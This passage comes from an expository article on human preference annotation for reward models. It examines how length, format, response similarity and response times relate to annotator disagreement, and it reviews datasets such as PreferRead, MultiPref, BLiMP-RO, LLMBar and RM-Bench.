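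Thurstone's formula, extended to include differences in taste, shows when this happens. Let ℓ be the length difference and m the longer response's average advantage in everything except length. Annotators value each unit of extra length at β on average, with a standard deviation of τ between people, and σ is the noise in a single judgment. Then

P(longer response chosen) = Φ((m + βℓ) / √(σ² + τ²ℓ²))

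The table gives disagreement for m = 1, β = 0.2 and σ = 1. The average annotator likes extra length by the same amount in both groups.

| Length difference ℓ | Everyone values length equally (τ = 0) | Tastes vary (τ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.43 |

In the first group, extra length adds to the longer response's advantage, so disagreement falls. In the second, extra length increasingly divides people who want detail from people who want brevity. For very large differences in length, the share choosing the longer response approaches Φ(β/τ), which is 58% here. Disagreement then depends on the average taste for length relative to how much that taste varies between people.

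Length can increase disagreement even when annotators' tastes don't vary. If the shorter response is better in other respects, a shared preference for longer responses can bring the vote closer to 50–50 by offsetting that advantage.

Testing for opposite effects is difficult because edit distance partly measures length. Turning a text of 100 characters into one of 1,000 takes at least 900 insertions, so a large length difference always means a large edit distance. Researchers would need to include both edit distance and length difference in the same analysis, or compare pairs with similar lengths but different amounts of shared wording. Otherwise, the two effects could partly cancel out. Embedding distance is less affected, since Qiu and colleagues found it almost unrelated to length.

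### Liking longer responses on average

Many studies find that people choose longer responses more often than shorter ones, but this doesn't show whether they disagree about length. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual comparison of human and language-model evaluators, the models chose the longer response about 60% of the time when the two differed by 40 to 100 words, and people chose it slightly more often.

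How often annotators choose the longer response doesn't determine how much they disagree. If they choose it 60% of the time, they might be unanimous on every pair, choosing the longer response on 60% of pairs and the shorter one on the rest, so disagreement is zero. Or they might split 60 to 40 on every pair, which gives a disagreement of 0.48.

The average preference for the longer response also doesn't keep growing with the difference in length, although the formula assumes it does. In *PARIKSHA*, this preference weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words. The researchers suspect that some of the longest responses contained gibberish, because models are less reliable in some of the languages tested.

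Length is also hard to separate from quality. In 66.9% of comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators chose the response that the researchers had designed to be better. About two thirds of the margin above chance was associated with length, but the better responses were also generally longer, so this doesn't prove that annotators were biased towards length. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) gives more reason to suspect such a bias, because annotators of clinical answers tended to prefer longer responses even when these were no safer.

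Length and format are also hard to separate, because longer responses tend to contain more lists and bold text. In one set of votes from a French chatbot arena, *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found that bold text was associated with 20.4% higher odds of winning. This fell to 11.0% after the researchers controlled for length and language. Some of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues attribute to verbosity may therefore be partly about format, and vice versa.

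### Do individual tastes differ?

Researchers need several judgments from each person to show that people disagree about length. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared participants' ratings of responses with their written feedback. Of the participants, 24% asked at least once for a longer or more detailed response, and 7% asked at least once for a shorter one. People who more often asked for shorter responses in their other conversations also gave length less weight in their ratings. This suggests that preferences about length persist across conversations, although requests made in the same conversation as the ratings were not clearly related to them.

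The evidence on format is stronger. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used a sparse autoencoder to break down the difference between two responses' embeddings into a few readable features, such as whether a response uses paragraphs or lists. They then estimated how much each feature's effect varied between annotators in the Community Alignment dataset.

Annotators disagreed most about paragraphs versus lists, with a standard deviation between annotators of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next most divisive feature. On average, they strongly preferred lists, and using paragraphs instead lowered a response's predicted win rate by 48 percentage points. But Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. The analysis controlled for length, so these differences don't simply reflect preferences for longer or shorter responses. However,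 it assumed that length had the same effect on everyone, so it can't show whether annotators also differ in their preferences for length.

Even people with different tastes can agree when one response is clearly better. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators compared the outputs of reasoning and non-reasoning models. Their agreement was barely above chance, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07. One annotator favored the reasoning models in 70% to 80% of comparisons on most criteria, while another chose them 36.7% of the time overall. Yet all seven agreed on three pairs with a clear difference in quality, though they didn't always prefer the reasoning model.

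### When similar responses hide disagreement

Annotators who agree on two similar responses may still want different things, because the responses may not give them a chance to show how they differ. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a response that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one.

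Suppose annotators are evenly divided over whether they prefer religious or secular responses. If a pair contains one of each, two randomly chosen annotators will disagree with probability 0.50. If both responses are secular and one is warmer, perhaps 80% of annotators will choose the warmer one, and the probability of disagreement falls to 0.32, even though annotators are still just as divided about religion.

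To find out how often this might happen, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. Each participant chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. Two responses reflected opposite values, one was balanced, and one was a language model's default answer. For most prompts, the opposite values were either secular versus traditional or self-expression versus survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security).

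Preferences varied widely within every country, but the 21 language models the researchers tested did not reflect this variety. The models' English responses were mostly secular and favored self-expression, which matched only 41% of participants' preferences. When the researchers sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included a traditional response and 30% included a survival-oriented one. Asking the model to write four responses with diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

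The researchers then trained models on both kinds of responses, and the models learned the intended values much better from the diverse sets. The study shows that similar candidates can hide differences in values. But GPT-4o, not people, chose the preferred responses in this experiment, so the study doesn't measure how much similar candidates reduce disagreement between human annotators.

The researchers also used the diverse method to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons. At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, so the dataset is well suited to measuring disagreement. But it is less useful for studying near-duplicates, because the method is meant to avoid similar responses.

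Movva and colleagues show that the choice of responses matters by comparing PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets whose annotators received the same instructions. PRISM sampled its responses from 21 models, and they differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model refused to answer. Community Alignment used one model, prompted for responses reflecting diverse values, and these differed more in content and values. The two datasets can therefore reveal different disagreements even among people with the same preferences.

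*Artificial Hivemind* also used deliberately varied responses. The researchers sorted the responses to each of 50 open-ended prompts into 15 clusters and took one response from each cluster. They collected 25 judgments on each of 10 pairs per prompt, or 12,500 in total. Annotators often disagreed on these pairs, but the study had no comparison group of pairs with similar responses.

It also measured disagreement by entropy, which treats strong and slight preferences as different answers. If all 25 annotators prefer the first response, 13 strongly and 12 slightly, entropy is about 1 bit out of a possible 2.3.

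Two responses can have high embedding similarity and still express different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared such responses to the same prompt and found a median cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of pairs scored above 0.8, the threshold that *Artificial Hivemind* had used as a sign of convergence.

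Responses with different wording may not give annotators a real choice either. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 responses compared time to a river. In about 65% of randomly drawn pairs, both responses would therefore use the river metaphor. Even if they shared few other words, an annotator who dislikes that metaphor could not choose a response without it.

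## Whether similar responses take longer to judge

Annotators might be slower to judge similar responses, because such responses are often close in value and people tend to hesitate between options they value about equally. Or they might be faster, because there is less to compare and the second response takes less time to read. The drift-diffusion model helps separate these effects because it predicts both a choice and the time it takes.

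### The drift-diffusion model

The model treats a decision as a running total that starts at zero and changes as the annotator gathers evidence for one response or the other. On average, the total moves towards the response they value more at a rate v, called the drift, but random noise also pushes it up and down. The annotator chooses the first response if the total reaches +a and the second if it reaches −a. Cautious annotators have a higher a, so they wait for more evidence.

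If the noise adds a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

P(first response chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

The function tanh(x) is close to x when x is small and approaches 1 as x grows, so the mean time approaches a² as v approaches zero. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a score difference of 2av. The drift-diffusion model therefore predicts the same vote probabilities as the Bradley–Terry model and also predicts how long judgments take.

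The table gives the results for a = 1, assuming every annotator has the same drift. The times are in the model's own units, not seconds.

| Drift v | Share choosing the first response | Disagreement | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| 4 | Over 0.99 | Under 0.01 | 0.25 |

The drift depends on the quality gap the annotator perceives, not on how alike the texts are. The responses in Pair 2 differ by one digit, but an annotator who spots the wrong boiling point has a high drift and decides quickly. An annotator comparing two unrelated essays of equal quality has a drift near zero and takes longer to choose.

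Similarity can still affect the drift indirectly. The model fixes the noise at 1, so v is the gap in value relative to the noise. If errors about similar responses cancel out, as Thurstone's model allows, then similar responses with a given gap have a higher drift and take less time. Shubatt and Yang's phone plans fit this idea, since people took longer over plans with more trade-offs even when the difference in cost was the same. Similar responses should therefore take longer to judge if they are closer in value, but less time if the gap is the same, which resembles the prediction for disagreement.

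Slow choices and disagreement don't always go together, however. Suppose half of the annotators have a drift of 2 on a pair and the other half have a drift of −2, because they want opposite things. Disagreement is 0.50, the same as for a near-tie, but the mean decision time is only 0.48. More caution also makes choices slower while reducing disagreement. If a doubles to 2 on a pair with a drift of 1, annotators take about two and a half times as long, but disagreement falls from 0.21 to 0.04. Pairs with more disagreement can therefore take longer to judge even if slower annotators are more reliable.

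### What response times could add to votes

Response times cost almost nothing to record, so researchers have tried to use them to train reward models. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, start from a simple consequence of the drift-diffusion model. If a choice of the first response counts as +1 and a choice of the second as −1, then for a = 1

quality gap = average choice / mean decision time

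With a gap of 2, the average choice is 0.96 and the mean time is 0.48. Dividing the average choice by the mean time gives 2, the original gap.

Decision time is most useful when votes are nearly unanimous. When the gap grows from 2 to 4, decision time halves, while the winning share rises only from 98.2% to 99.97%, a change that would take thousands of votes to measure. Votes are more useful for small gaps. When the gap grows from 0 to 0.5, the winning share rises from 50% to 73%, but decision time falls by only 8%.

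According to formulas that Sawarni and colleagues derive for simple reward models, learning from votes alone would take about seven times as many comparisons as learning from votes and response times together if every pair had a gap of 2. It would take only about 1.2 times as many if every pair had a gap of 0.5, and the advantage of including response times disappears as the gap approaches zero. If similar responses usually have small gaps, response time is least informative about the size of the gap for those pairs.

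Using the formula also requires the mean decision time for each pair, but most pairs have only one annotator. Researchers have to estimate the mean from other pairs, and a mistake carries over to the gap. If the estimate is 0.60 instead of 0.48, the division gives a gap of 1.61 instead of 2. Sawarni and colleagues reduce this error by starting with a rough estimate of the gap and correcting it with the observed times:

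corrected gap = (average choice − (average observed time − estimated time) × rough gap) / estimated time

With a rough gap of 1.8, the corrected gap is 1.96. If the rough gap were exactly right, the error in the estimated time would cancel completely. In practice, the method applies this correction across a dataset, where each pair may have a single choice and a single time.

The researchers tested the method on artificial data and on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 images that models generated from text prompts. The method recovered the quality gaps more accurately than training on choices alone. However, the response times were simulated, not measured from people. For the images, an automatic scorer called PickScore supplied the "true" quality gaps, and the researchers used the drift-diffusion model to simulate both choices and times from them. The experiments therefore show how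 much response times could help if people followed the model, but not whether people do. They also involved no judgments of text.

The method also assumes that everyone has the same preferences and that researchers can separate decision time from non-decision time, the time people need to take in the options before weighing them. Researchers often treat non-decision time as constant for images, but Sawarni and colleagues note that in language tasks it may depend on the text. An annotator may spend a minute and a half reading two responses and a few seconds choosing between them, so even a small error in the estimated reading time could be larger than the entire decision time.

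### Finding a difference and judging it

Taken literally, the drift-diffusion model predicts that Pair 1 will be among the slowest to judge, because most annotators have a drift of zero. But an annotator who doesn't notice the missing space sees no difference between the responses, so they can guess or declare a tie as soon as they finish reading.

In the model, such an annotator lowers the boundary. At a drift of zero the mean time is a², so halving a cuts the time to a quarter. Annotators spend their time on an indistinguishable pair searching for a difference, and they decide for themselves when to give up. The search may take a few seconds for two short sentences. For two near-copies of 300 words, a careless annotator may stop almost immediately, while a careful one may check them line by line. Very similar responses could therefore produce both unusually short and unusually long times.

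Experiments with pictures show that the effect of similarity on speed depends on the task. *What Difference Reveals About Similarity* (Sagi, Gentner and Lovett, 2012) reports four experiments in which people were faster to say that two images differed when the images were very dissimilar. When they had to name a specific difference, people were faster if the images were similar.

Lovett, Sagi and colleagues, in *Modeling Perceptual Similarity as Analogy Resolves the Paradox of Difference Detection*, give detailed times for a related experiment. Each picture had five silhouettes in a frame. The researchers varied how many silhouettes two pictures had in common and, separately, whether the silhouettes had a similar layout. Twenty students judged whether the pictures were the same or different, and 33 others typed a difference. These are the average times in seconds:

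| Layout | Shared silhouettes | Saying "different" | Starting to type a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Many | 1.67 | 3.93 |
| Similar | Few | 1.24 | 4.06 |
| Different | Many | 1.15 | 4.27 |
| Different | Few | 1.11 | 4.19 |

A similar layout slowed the students when they only had to say "different" but helped them when they had to name a difference. Many shared silhouettes also slowed them on the first task but had no clear effect on the second.

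Both papers explain this by proposing that people compare things in two stages. They first look for matching parts, and if they find very few, they can immediately say that the pictures differ. To name a difference, they usually have to work out which part of one picture corresponds to which part of the other. This is easier when the pictures have the same structure.

Students in the same-or-different task missed the difference in about 17% of their answers to non-identical pairs, and Lovett and colleagues excluded these answers from the response times. The table therefore shows how quickly people detect a difference, but not how quickly they give up when they don't see one.

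People also find it easier to name differences between words when the words are similar. In *Structural Alignment in Comparison*, Gentner and Markman gave 32 students five minutes to write down one difference for as many of 40 word pairs as they could, starting with the easiest. On average, the students wrote a difference for 11.4 similar pairs, such as hotel and motel, but only 5.9 dissimilar pairs, such as magazine and kitten. Most of the extra differences contrasted the two items on a shared property, such as price (a hotel is expensive and a motel is cheap). Students might have skipped the dissimilar pairs because they looked harder, so Gentner and Markman repeated the experiment, giving similar pairs to one group and dissimilar pairs to another. The group with similar pairs still found more differences, 18.4 against 13.8.

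Choosing the better of two responses is more like naming a difference between them than reporting whether there is one, because the annotator needs something to base the choice on. This suggests that similar responses may be faster to judge if the difference is large enough to notice. In Pair 2, the two temperatures are in the same place in otherwise identical sentences, so they are easy to compare. But these experiments didn't ask for preferences, and an annotator can spot a difference immediately and still take a long time to decide whether it matters.

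The effect of layout also gives reason to doubt that surface similarity measures would predict how quickly people judge responses. Two responses that cover the same points in the same order might be easy to compare even if they share few words, yet their edit distance would be high. If the facts are the same but the order differs, the embeddings might be nearly identical while the responses are harder to compare point by point. Nobody seems to have tested this with language-model responses.

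### How annotators read a pair

The closest test on such responses comes from *Tracing How Annotators Think*, which introduced PreferRead, a dataset of 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness data that Anthropic collected for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Three people judged each pair. The 300 participants, all native English speakers, judged ten pairs each.

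The interface blurred the text, and annotators had to move the mouse over it to read it. The researchers could therefore record which words each annotator read, for how long and in what order. Some participants in a pilot study complained that the interface slowed them down, so the times are probably longer than for ordinary reading.

Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25. The researchers then compared annotators who agreed with each other on a pair with annotators who did not:

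| Measure | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms |
| Moves between the prompt and the responses | 2.42 | 2.56 |
| Share of words read | 58% | 57% |

The differences in reading time and moves are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. The two responses together averaged about 272 words, so annotators who disagreed spent roughly six seconds longer on them. If both responses were one standard deviation longer than average, the extra words alone would add more than 50 seconds.

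The comparison may understate how much slower people are on contentious pairs. When three annotators split, two of them still agree, so the group that agreed includes many judgments of contentious pairs. On the other hand, the researchers didn't compare each annotator's slow judgments with their own fast ones, so part of the difference could arise because slower annotators disagree more with others on any pair.

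In 54% of judgments, the annotator re-read the prompt or a response, meaning they left it and later returned to it for at least a second. They re-read the response they eventually chose in 38% of judgments and the one they rejected in 25%. Of the annotators who re-read anything, 74% went back to their chosen response last, as if to confirm the choice.

Annotators who agreed were more likely to re-read. Going back and forth between the two responses happened in 18% of judgments and was associated with disagreement. The drift-diffusion model offers a plausible explanation. Re-reading as a final check is a sign of caution, which makes choices slower but more consistent, while going back and forth suggests a low drift rate, which makes them slower and less consistent. An extra ten seconds could therefore accompany either agreement or disagreement.

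The researchers expected annotators to re-read more when the two responses were similar, so they measured the similarity of each pair with Sentence-BERT, an embedding model. They found no relationship between cosine similarity and how often annotators re-read a response.

This is only a partial test of whether similar responses take longer to judge. An annotator can take a long time without re-reading, by reading each response slowly or thinking before clicking. The analysis also combined all re-reading of responses, so the total could stay the same if similar responses led to more going back and forth but fewer final checks. Finally, similar responses could take longer to judge because they are closer in quality, but less time because they are easier to compare. These effects could offset each other, and the analysis can't separate them without an estimate of the quality gap.

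Even the recorded reading times don't fully capture hesitation. To remove distractions, the researchers discarded any stop of more than four seconds on a word, but some of these may have been pauses for thought.

PreferRead also shows how annotators can miss a difference. Its annotators skipped more words towards the end of responses, especially the ones they rejected, which suggests that they often decided before they finished reading. If two long responses are identical until one gives a wrong figure in the last paragraph, some annotators may never reach the error. They would judge the pair quickly, but they would be guessing, even though the difference matters.

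The PreferRead data are public and include the texts, choices and reading times, so researchers could test the question more directly. They would need to compare each annotator's reading times on more and less similar pairs, while controlling for length. Each annotator judged only ten pairs, so researchers would have to combine results from many annotators.

### Comparing like with like

Most datasets with timing data record only the total time spent on each pair, which depends on much more than the difficulty of the choice. Long responses take longer to read, and some people read twice as fast as others. An annotator may take a break with the page open. Experts may be faster than crowdworkers because they know the answer, or slower because they check details that crowdworkers ignore.

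Kaufmann and colleagues' ResponseRank method deals with some of these problems by comparing times only within groups, such as pairs of similar length judged by one annotator. Suppose Ana takes 20 seconds on one pair and 40 on another, while Ben takes 60 and 90 seconds on two pairs. Pooling the times would suggest that both of Ana's preferences are stronger than both of Ben's. Comparing each annotator's times separately implies only that Ana's preference was probably stronger on her 20-second pair than on her 40-second one, and likewise for Ben's two pairs. The method also uses only the order of the times, so a ten-minute break distorts the results no more than any other delay that produces the same order.

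The method then trains a reward model to reproduce both the choices and this order. If s₁ and s₂ are the score differences in favor of the chosen responses on a fast pair and a slow pair, the probability that the model gives to the observed order is

P = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)

The 1 in each denominator stands for a score difference of zero, so the probability is high only if the model also prefers the responses that the annotators chose. With s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 0.5, P is 0.46, and swapping the two values lowers it to 0.14. Training therefore pushes the model to assign a larger score difference to the pair that the annotator judged faster. If a group contains only one pair, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

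Kaufmann and colleagues first tested this on choices and response times simulated with the drift-diffusion model, with some groups of judgments made much slower than others. A model that learned from choices alone predicted 76.3% of new choices correctly. Adding times within groups raised this slightly, to 77.7%, but pooling times across groups lowered it to 69.9%. Using raw times can therefore reduce accuracy when annotators work at different speeds.

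The method did not work with the times that real annotators took on MultiPref. Kaufmann and colleagues compared times only between judgments by the same annotator on pairs of similar length. The table sets the result beside those for stated strength and annotator agreement, as scores on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench:

| Information used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Choices only | 52.6 |
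| Choices and a random order | 47.7 |
| Choices and response time | 47.2 |
| Choices and stated strength | 53.2 |
| Choices and annotator agreement | 55.6 |

Response time was no more useful than a random order, and both gave worse results than ignoring order. Since agreement did raise the score, the problem seems to be the recorded times rather than the method.

The correlations in MultiPref support this. For a typical annotator, time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with consensus among the four annotators. Choices were slightly faster on pairs where people agreed, as expected, but this correlation explains less than 1% of the variation. It weakened to −0.05 when the researchers also compared only texts of similar length, partly because longer texts took more time and had slightly less consensus.

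One likely reason is that the recorded time includes more than choosing a response. MultiPref's annotators also rated the strength of their preference, judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and gave reasons. An annotator might choose immediately and then spend two minutes explaining why. Differences in taste would also weaken the correlation, because people with firm but opposite preferences can all decide quickly. Measuring consensus with only four annotators would weaken it further.

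Kaufmann and colleagues did not test whether similar responses took longer to judge. They also dropped ties, about 26% of the annotations, from training and testing. The time annotators took to declare a tie could help show whether people give up quickly when they see no difference or search for a long time first.

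## Minimal pairs: tiny differences, clear or absent preferences

In most preference data, responses with similar text also tend to be close in quality, so it is hard to tell whether similar text or similar quality makes annotators disagree. Minimal pairs help separate the two because their texts differ in only one small, controlled respect, such as a fact, a negation, the tone, or whether the response follows an instruction. The texts look alike, but how far apart they are in quality depends on the change. If similarity alone caused disagreement, annotators would split on these pairs even when the change mattered to them.

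### How to build a minimal pair

The builder of a minimal pair changes only one thing in a response. The builder also supplies the label, marking the edited version as worse if the edit inserts an error. People then check the pair, because the inserted "error" may be true or the edit may have changed something else.

The design of a minimal pair determines its label, so these datasets don't need annotator votes, and some have none. When people did vote, researchers often report how often annotators matched the builder's label rather than each other. If each annotator independently matches the label with probability a, two annotators disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), or about 0.08 at a = 0.96. Applying this formula to the average a gives an upper limit, because average disagreement is lower when some pairs are harder than others.

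The question about boiling water shows what a full test would need. The first response in every pair is "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level." The table lists the second responses.

| | Correct temperature | Wrong temperature |
|---|---|---|
| **Nearly the same wording** | Water boils at 100°C at sea level. (Pair 1) | Water boils at 110 °C at sea level. (Pair 2) |
| **Different wording** | At sea level, the boiling point of water is 100 °C. (Pair 3) | At sea level, the boiling point of water is 110 °C. |

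Pairs 1 and 2 are equally similar by edit distance, so if annotators disagree more on one of them, the difference must come from what the edit changed. The right-hand column has the same mistake in Pair 2 and in a reworded version, so comparing the two shows whether similarity matters when the quality gap stays about the same. If annotators' errors in judging similar responses cancel out, as Thurstone's formula allows, they should disagree less on Pair 2 than on the reworded version.

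Most existing datasets contain only pairs like Pair 2, where the builder expected the edit to matter. These datasets can show that people agree about very similar texts, but not how often small differences matter in ordinary data.

### Grammar

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67,000 pairs of English sentences, divided into 67 types, to test language models on grammar. One pair is "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A program filled in templates written by linguists, and each template determined which sentence was correct. Twenty crowdworkers then judged five pairs of each type.

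Individual workers chose the correct sentence 88.6% of the time, so average disagreement was at most 0.20. The majority was right on 96.4% of pairs. Agreement varied a lot between kinds of edit, even when only one word changed. Workers were right 97.5% of the time on pairs such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself", but only 83.9% of the time on pairs such as "There was bound to be a fish escaping" and "There was unable to be a fish escaping". Disagreement was therefore at most 0.05 on the first kind of pair and 0.27 on the second.

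A Romanian version, *BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026), allows a more direct measurement of disagreement. It has roughly ten sentence pairs for each of 50 grammatical phenomena. Of 260 university students, nearly all native speakers, between 50 and 56 judged each pair by choosing the more natural sentence. They chose the intended sentence 96% of the time. Two students judging the same pair agreed 93.1% of the time, so disagreement was 0.07. The intended sentence came first in half of the trials, so always clicking the first option would not have produced this result.

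In 20 of the pairs, both sentences were grammatical. Some differed only in whether the speaker states a pronoun that Romanian usually leaves out. Participants still chose the intended sentence 97.1% of the time, so people can agree almost unanimously on a preference between nearly identical sentences even when neither contains an outright error. But the researchers had expected a strong preference in these pairs.

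Sentences in BLiMP-RO have a median length of six words, so a changed word is hard to overlook. Chatbot responses are usually much longer.

### Instructions and facts

For responses, the best agreement figure comes from LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs described in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023). In each pair, one response follows the instruction and the other doesn't. The builders set the labels, and two co-authors who had not worked on the pairs then judged a sample of 80. They agreed on 75 (94%), compared with 63% and 66% agreement in two ordinary preference datasets. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

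However, many of these pairs are not near-copies. In the largest group, the better response is a weaker model's answer to the instruction, and the worse response is a stronger source's answer to a related but different instruction. The two responses may therefore share little text. This makes LLMBar good evidence that people agree when they have a clear criterion, but weaker evidence about how surface similarity affects agreement.

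*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a test for reward models, has more closely matched pairs. In one pair, the correct response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says quantum entanglement. The sentences are otherwise identical. One reward model scored the responses 4.48 and 4.47, a gap that predicts an almost even vote under the Bradley–Terry model. A physicist would choose correctly at once, but someone who doesn't know the terms might notice the changed word and still have to guess.

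To make the pairs on general knowledge, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 519 prompts. They showed it 23 examples of corrupted sentences, including one that adds Mexico to the countries of the Amazon rainforest, and had it corrupt its own answers in the same way. Annotators checked that the original answers were correct and that the new versions contained an error. At most 183 prompts, about a third, remained. Because the annotators checked facts and didn't choose between responses, their work doesn't measure disagreement.

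RM-Bench also comes close to the right-hand column of the boiling-water table. It has each correct and wrong answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting, so researchers can compare the same mistake in matching and in different styles. The reward model with the highest overall score was right on 74.7% of pairs with matching styles. When the styles differed, it was right 89.0% of the time if the correct answer had the richer style and 46.6% if the wrong answer did, an average of 67.8%. This fits the prediction that a given quality gap is easier to see between similar responses, but these results come only from reward models, and human votes on the same comparisons would be more useful here.

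Builders can also make pairs by improving a response instead of damaging it. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called CLAIR. A smaller model answers a prompt, GPT-4 Turbo revises the answer with as few changes as possible, and the revision counts as the better response.

In practice, the changes were extensive, with an average edit distance of 1,108 characters. In one example, the revision corrects the number of Paris restaurants in a table from two to three, but it also adds a remark about the city's culinary fame. If not for the mistake, some annotators might prefer the shorter original. Looser edits make the builder's label a less reliable guide to which response people would choose.

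| Dataset | What differs | Source of the label | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Usually one word | Templates | 88.6% with the label |
| BLiMP-RO | One grammatical feature | Linguists | 93.1% between participants |
| LLMBar | Whether the response follows the instruction | Builders | 94% between two co-authors |
| RM-Bench, general knowledge | An inserted error | Builders, with a fact check | No vote |
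| CLAIR | A revision by a stronger model | Builders | No vote |

### Why ordinary annotators might agree less

These annotators had an easier task than usual. Zeng and colleagues asked only which response followed the instruction better, while annotators usually also have to decide how much tone, detail and accuracy matter. The people who checked RM-Bench knew that each wrong answer was supposed to contain an error. Popa and colleagues gave participants no such hint, but each participant judged at least 100 short pairs and would soon have learned to look for a single difference.

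Ordinary annotators may miss a small error, and if they then guess, the vote moves towards 50–50. They are more likely to miss it in a long answer, since the annotators in PreferRead skipped many of the words.

The other reason for caution is that builders remove unclear pairs. Zeng and colleagues changed or discarded any pair in which neither response was objectively better. If annotators split evenly on half of the original pairs and 95 to 5 on the rest, two randomly chosen annotators would disagree about 30% of the time. Dropping the evenly split pairs would lower that to about 10%, making annotators look much more consistent than they were on the original set.

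The excluded items can't explain the low disagreement on BLiMP-RO. Popa and colleagues left out only 20 of 528 items, so even if participants had split evenly on all 20, disagreement would have been about 0.09 instead of 0.07. But the linguists had already chosen contrasts that they expected native speakers to recognize. Changing a response from formal to friendly is also a small edit, but we have no reason to expect annotators to agree as much about which version is better.

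### Weak agreement on very short outputs

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, found almost no agreement among annotators rating emoji summaries. Eight language models each summarized the emotion in a sentence with one to five emojis, and three fluent Bangla speakers rated the results for 290 sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.014, barely above chance.

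This is weaker evidence that people disagree about small differences than it may seem, because the outputs were short but not necessarily similar. Each model chose its own emojis, so two outputs for the same sentence could have none in common. The average number of emojis also varied by model, from 2.6 to almost 5.

Part of the problem was that the annotators used the scale differently. Their average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Suppose one person rates three outputs 2, 3 and 2, and another rates them 4, 5 and 4. They agree about which output is best, but alpha is −0.36 because it counts the difference in level as disagreement. A forced choice between two outputs would remove this difference.

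It would not have produced strong agreement, though. Correlations ignore whether one annotator gives higher scores overall than another, and the correlations between the three annotators were still only 0.17 or 0.18. If their preferences between two outputs were normally distributed and correlated just as weakly, any two would make the same choice about 55% of the time.

Taste explains some of the remaining disagreement. One annotator gave an extra 0.33 points for each additional emoji, while another rated longer outputs slightly lower, though that effect could be due to chance. Three more emojis would raise the first annotator's rating by about one point and barely change the second's. By comparison, the average ratings of the best and worst models differed by only 0.34 points. Each annotator rated 2,320 outputs, so the first annotator's preference for emojis was consistent.

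The study's results are therefore more consistent with small quality gaps and divided taste than with an effect of similarity. Sadab and Sakhawat did not compare agreement on similar outputs with agreement on dissimilar ones, so their alpha is not evidence that similarity causes disagreement.

### Changing the situation instead of the response

A small change to the prompt can also reverse which response is better. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) changes the user's situation but keeps the request and the candidate replies the same. For example, someone whose only coffee is single-origin and poured by hand wants advice on what to buy at a counter in a market. In one version, they have enough credit for anything on the menu. In the other, they can afford only coffee from the self-serve urn, so recommending their favorite kind no longer makes sense.

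Two annotators judged 400 situations and agreed 99.25% of the time (kappa 0.985) on whether the user's preference should guide the answer, a judgment that depstarted on a small edit to the situation. They agreed less about which replies were acceptable, matching on 87.7% of individual judgments (kappa 0.73) and picking exactly the same set of replies in only 62% of situations.

Raw agreement can mislead on a carefully cleaned dataset, as one of the other checks shows. The annotators agreed 97.75% of the time on whether requests sounded natural and could be answered, but only because they accepted nearly everything. One rejected three situations and the other rejected six, with no overlap, so kappa was −0.01.

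PairPref also shows the limits of measures that use only the responses. Before the check, Lu and colleagues had revised situations in 107 of the 200 pairs without changing the responses. In 16 of these pairs, both annotators thought the preference applied in the opposite situation from the one originally intended. The responses were exactly as similar as before, although a different one was now appropriate.

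### What a similarity filter discards

One reason to drop pairs of similar responses before training a reward model is that annotators may often guess on them. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tried this, using embeddings to measure similarity. They first compared HH-RLHF, the public version of Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness data, with UltraFeedback, in which language models supplied both the responses and the labels. HH-RLHF contained many more similar pairs, probably because its responses came from closely related models.

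The researchers then trained reward models only on pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.8 and compared them with models trained on the same number of random pairs. Filtering often improved accuracy for a model with 350 million parameters but made little difference for models with 1 billion or more. These were small, early models, so the result may not hold for current ones. The comparison also kept the amount of data fixed, whereas filtering normally reduces it.

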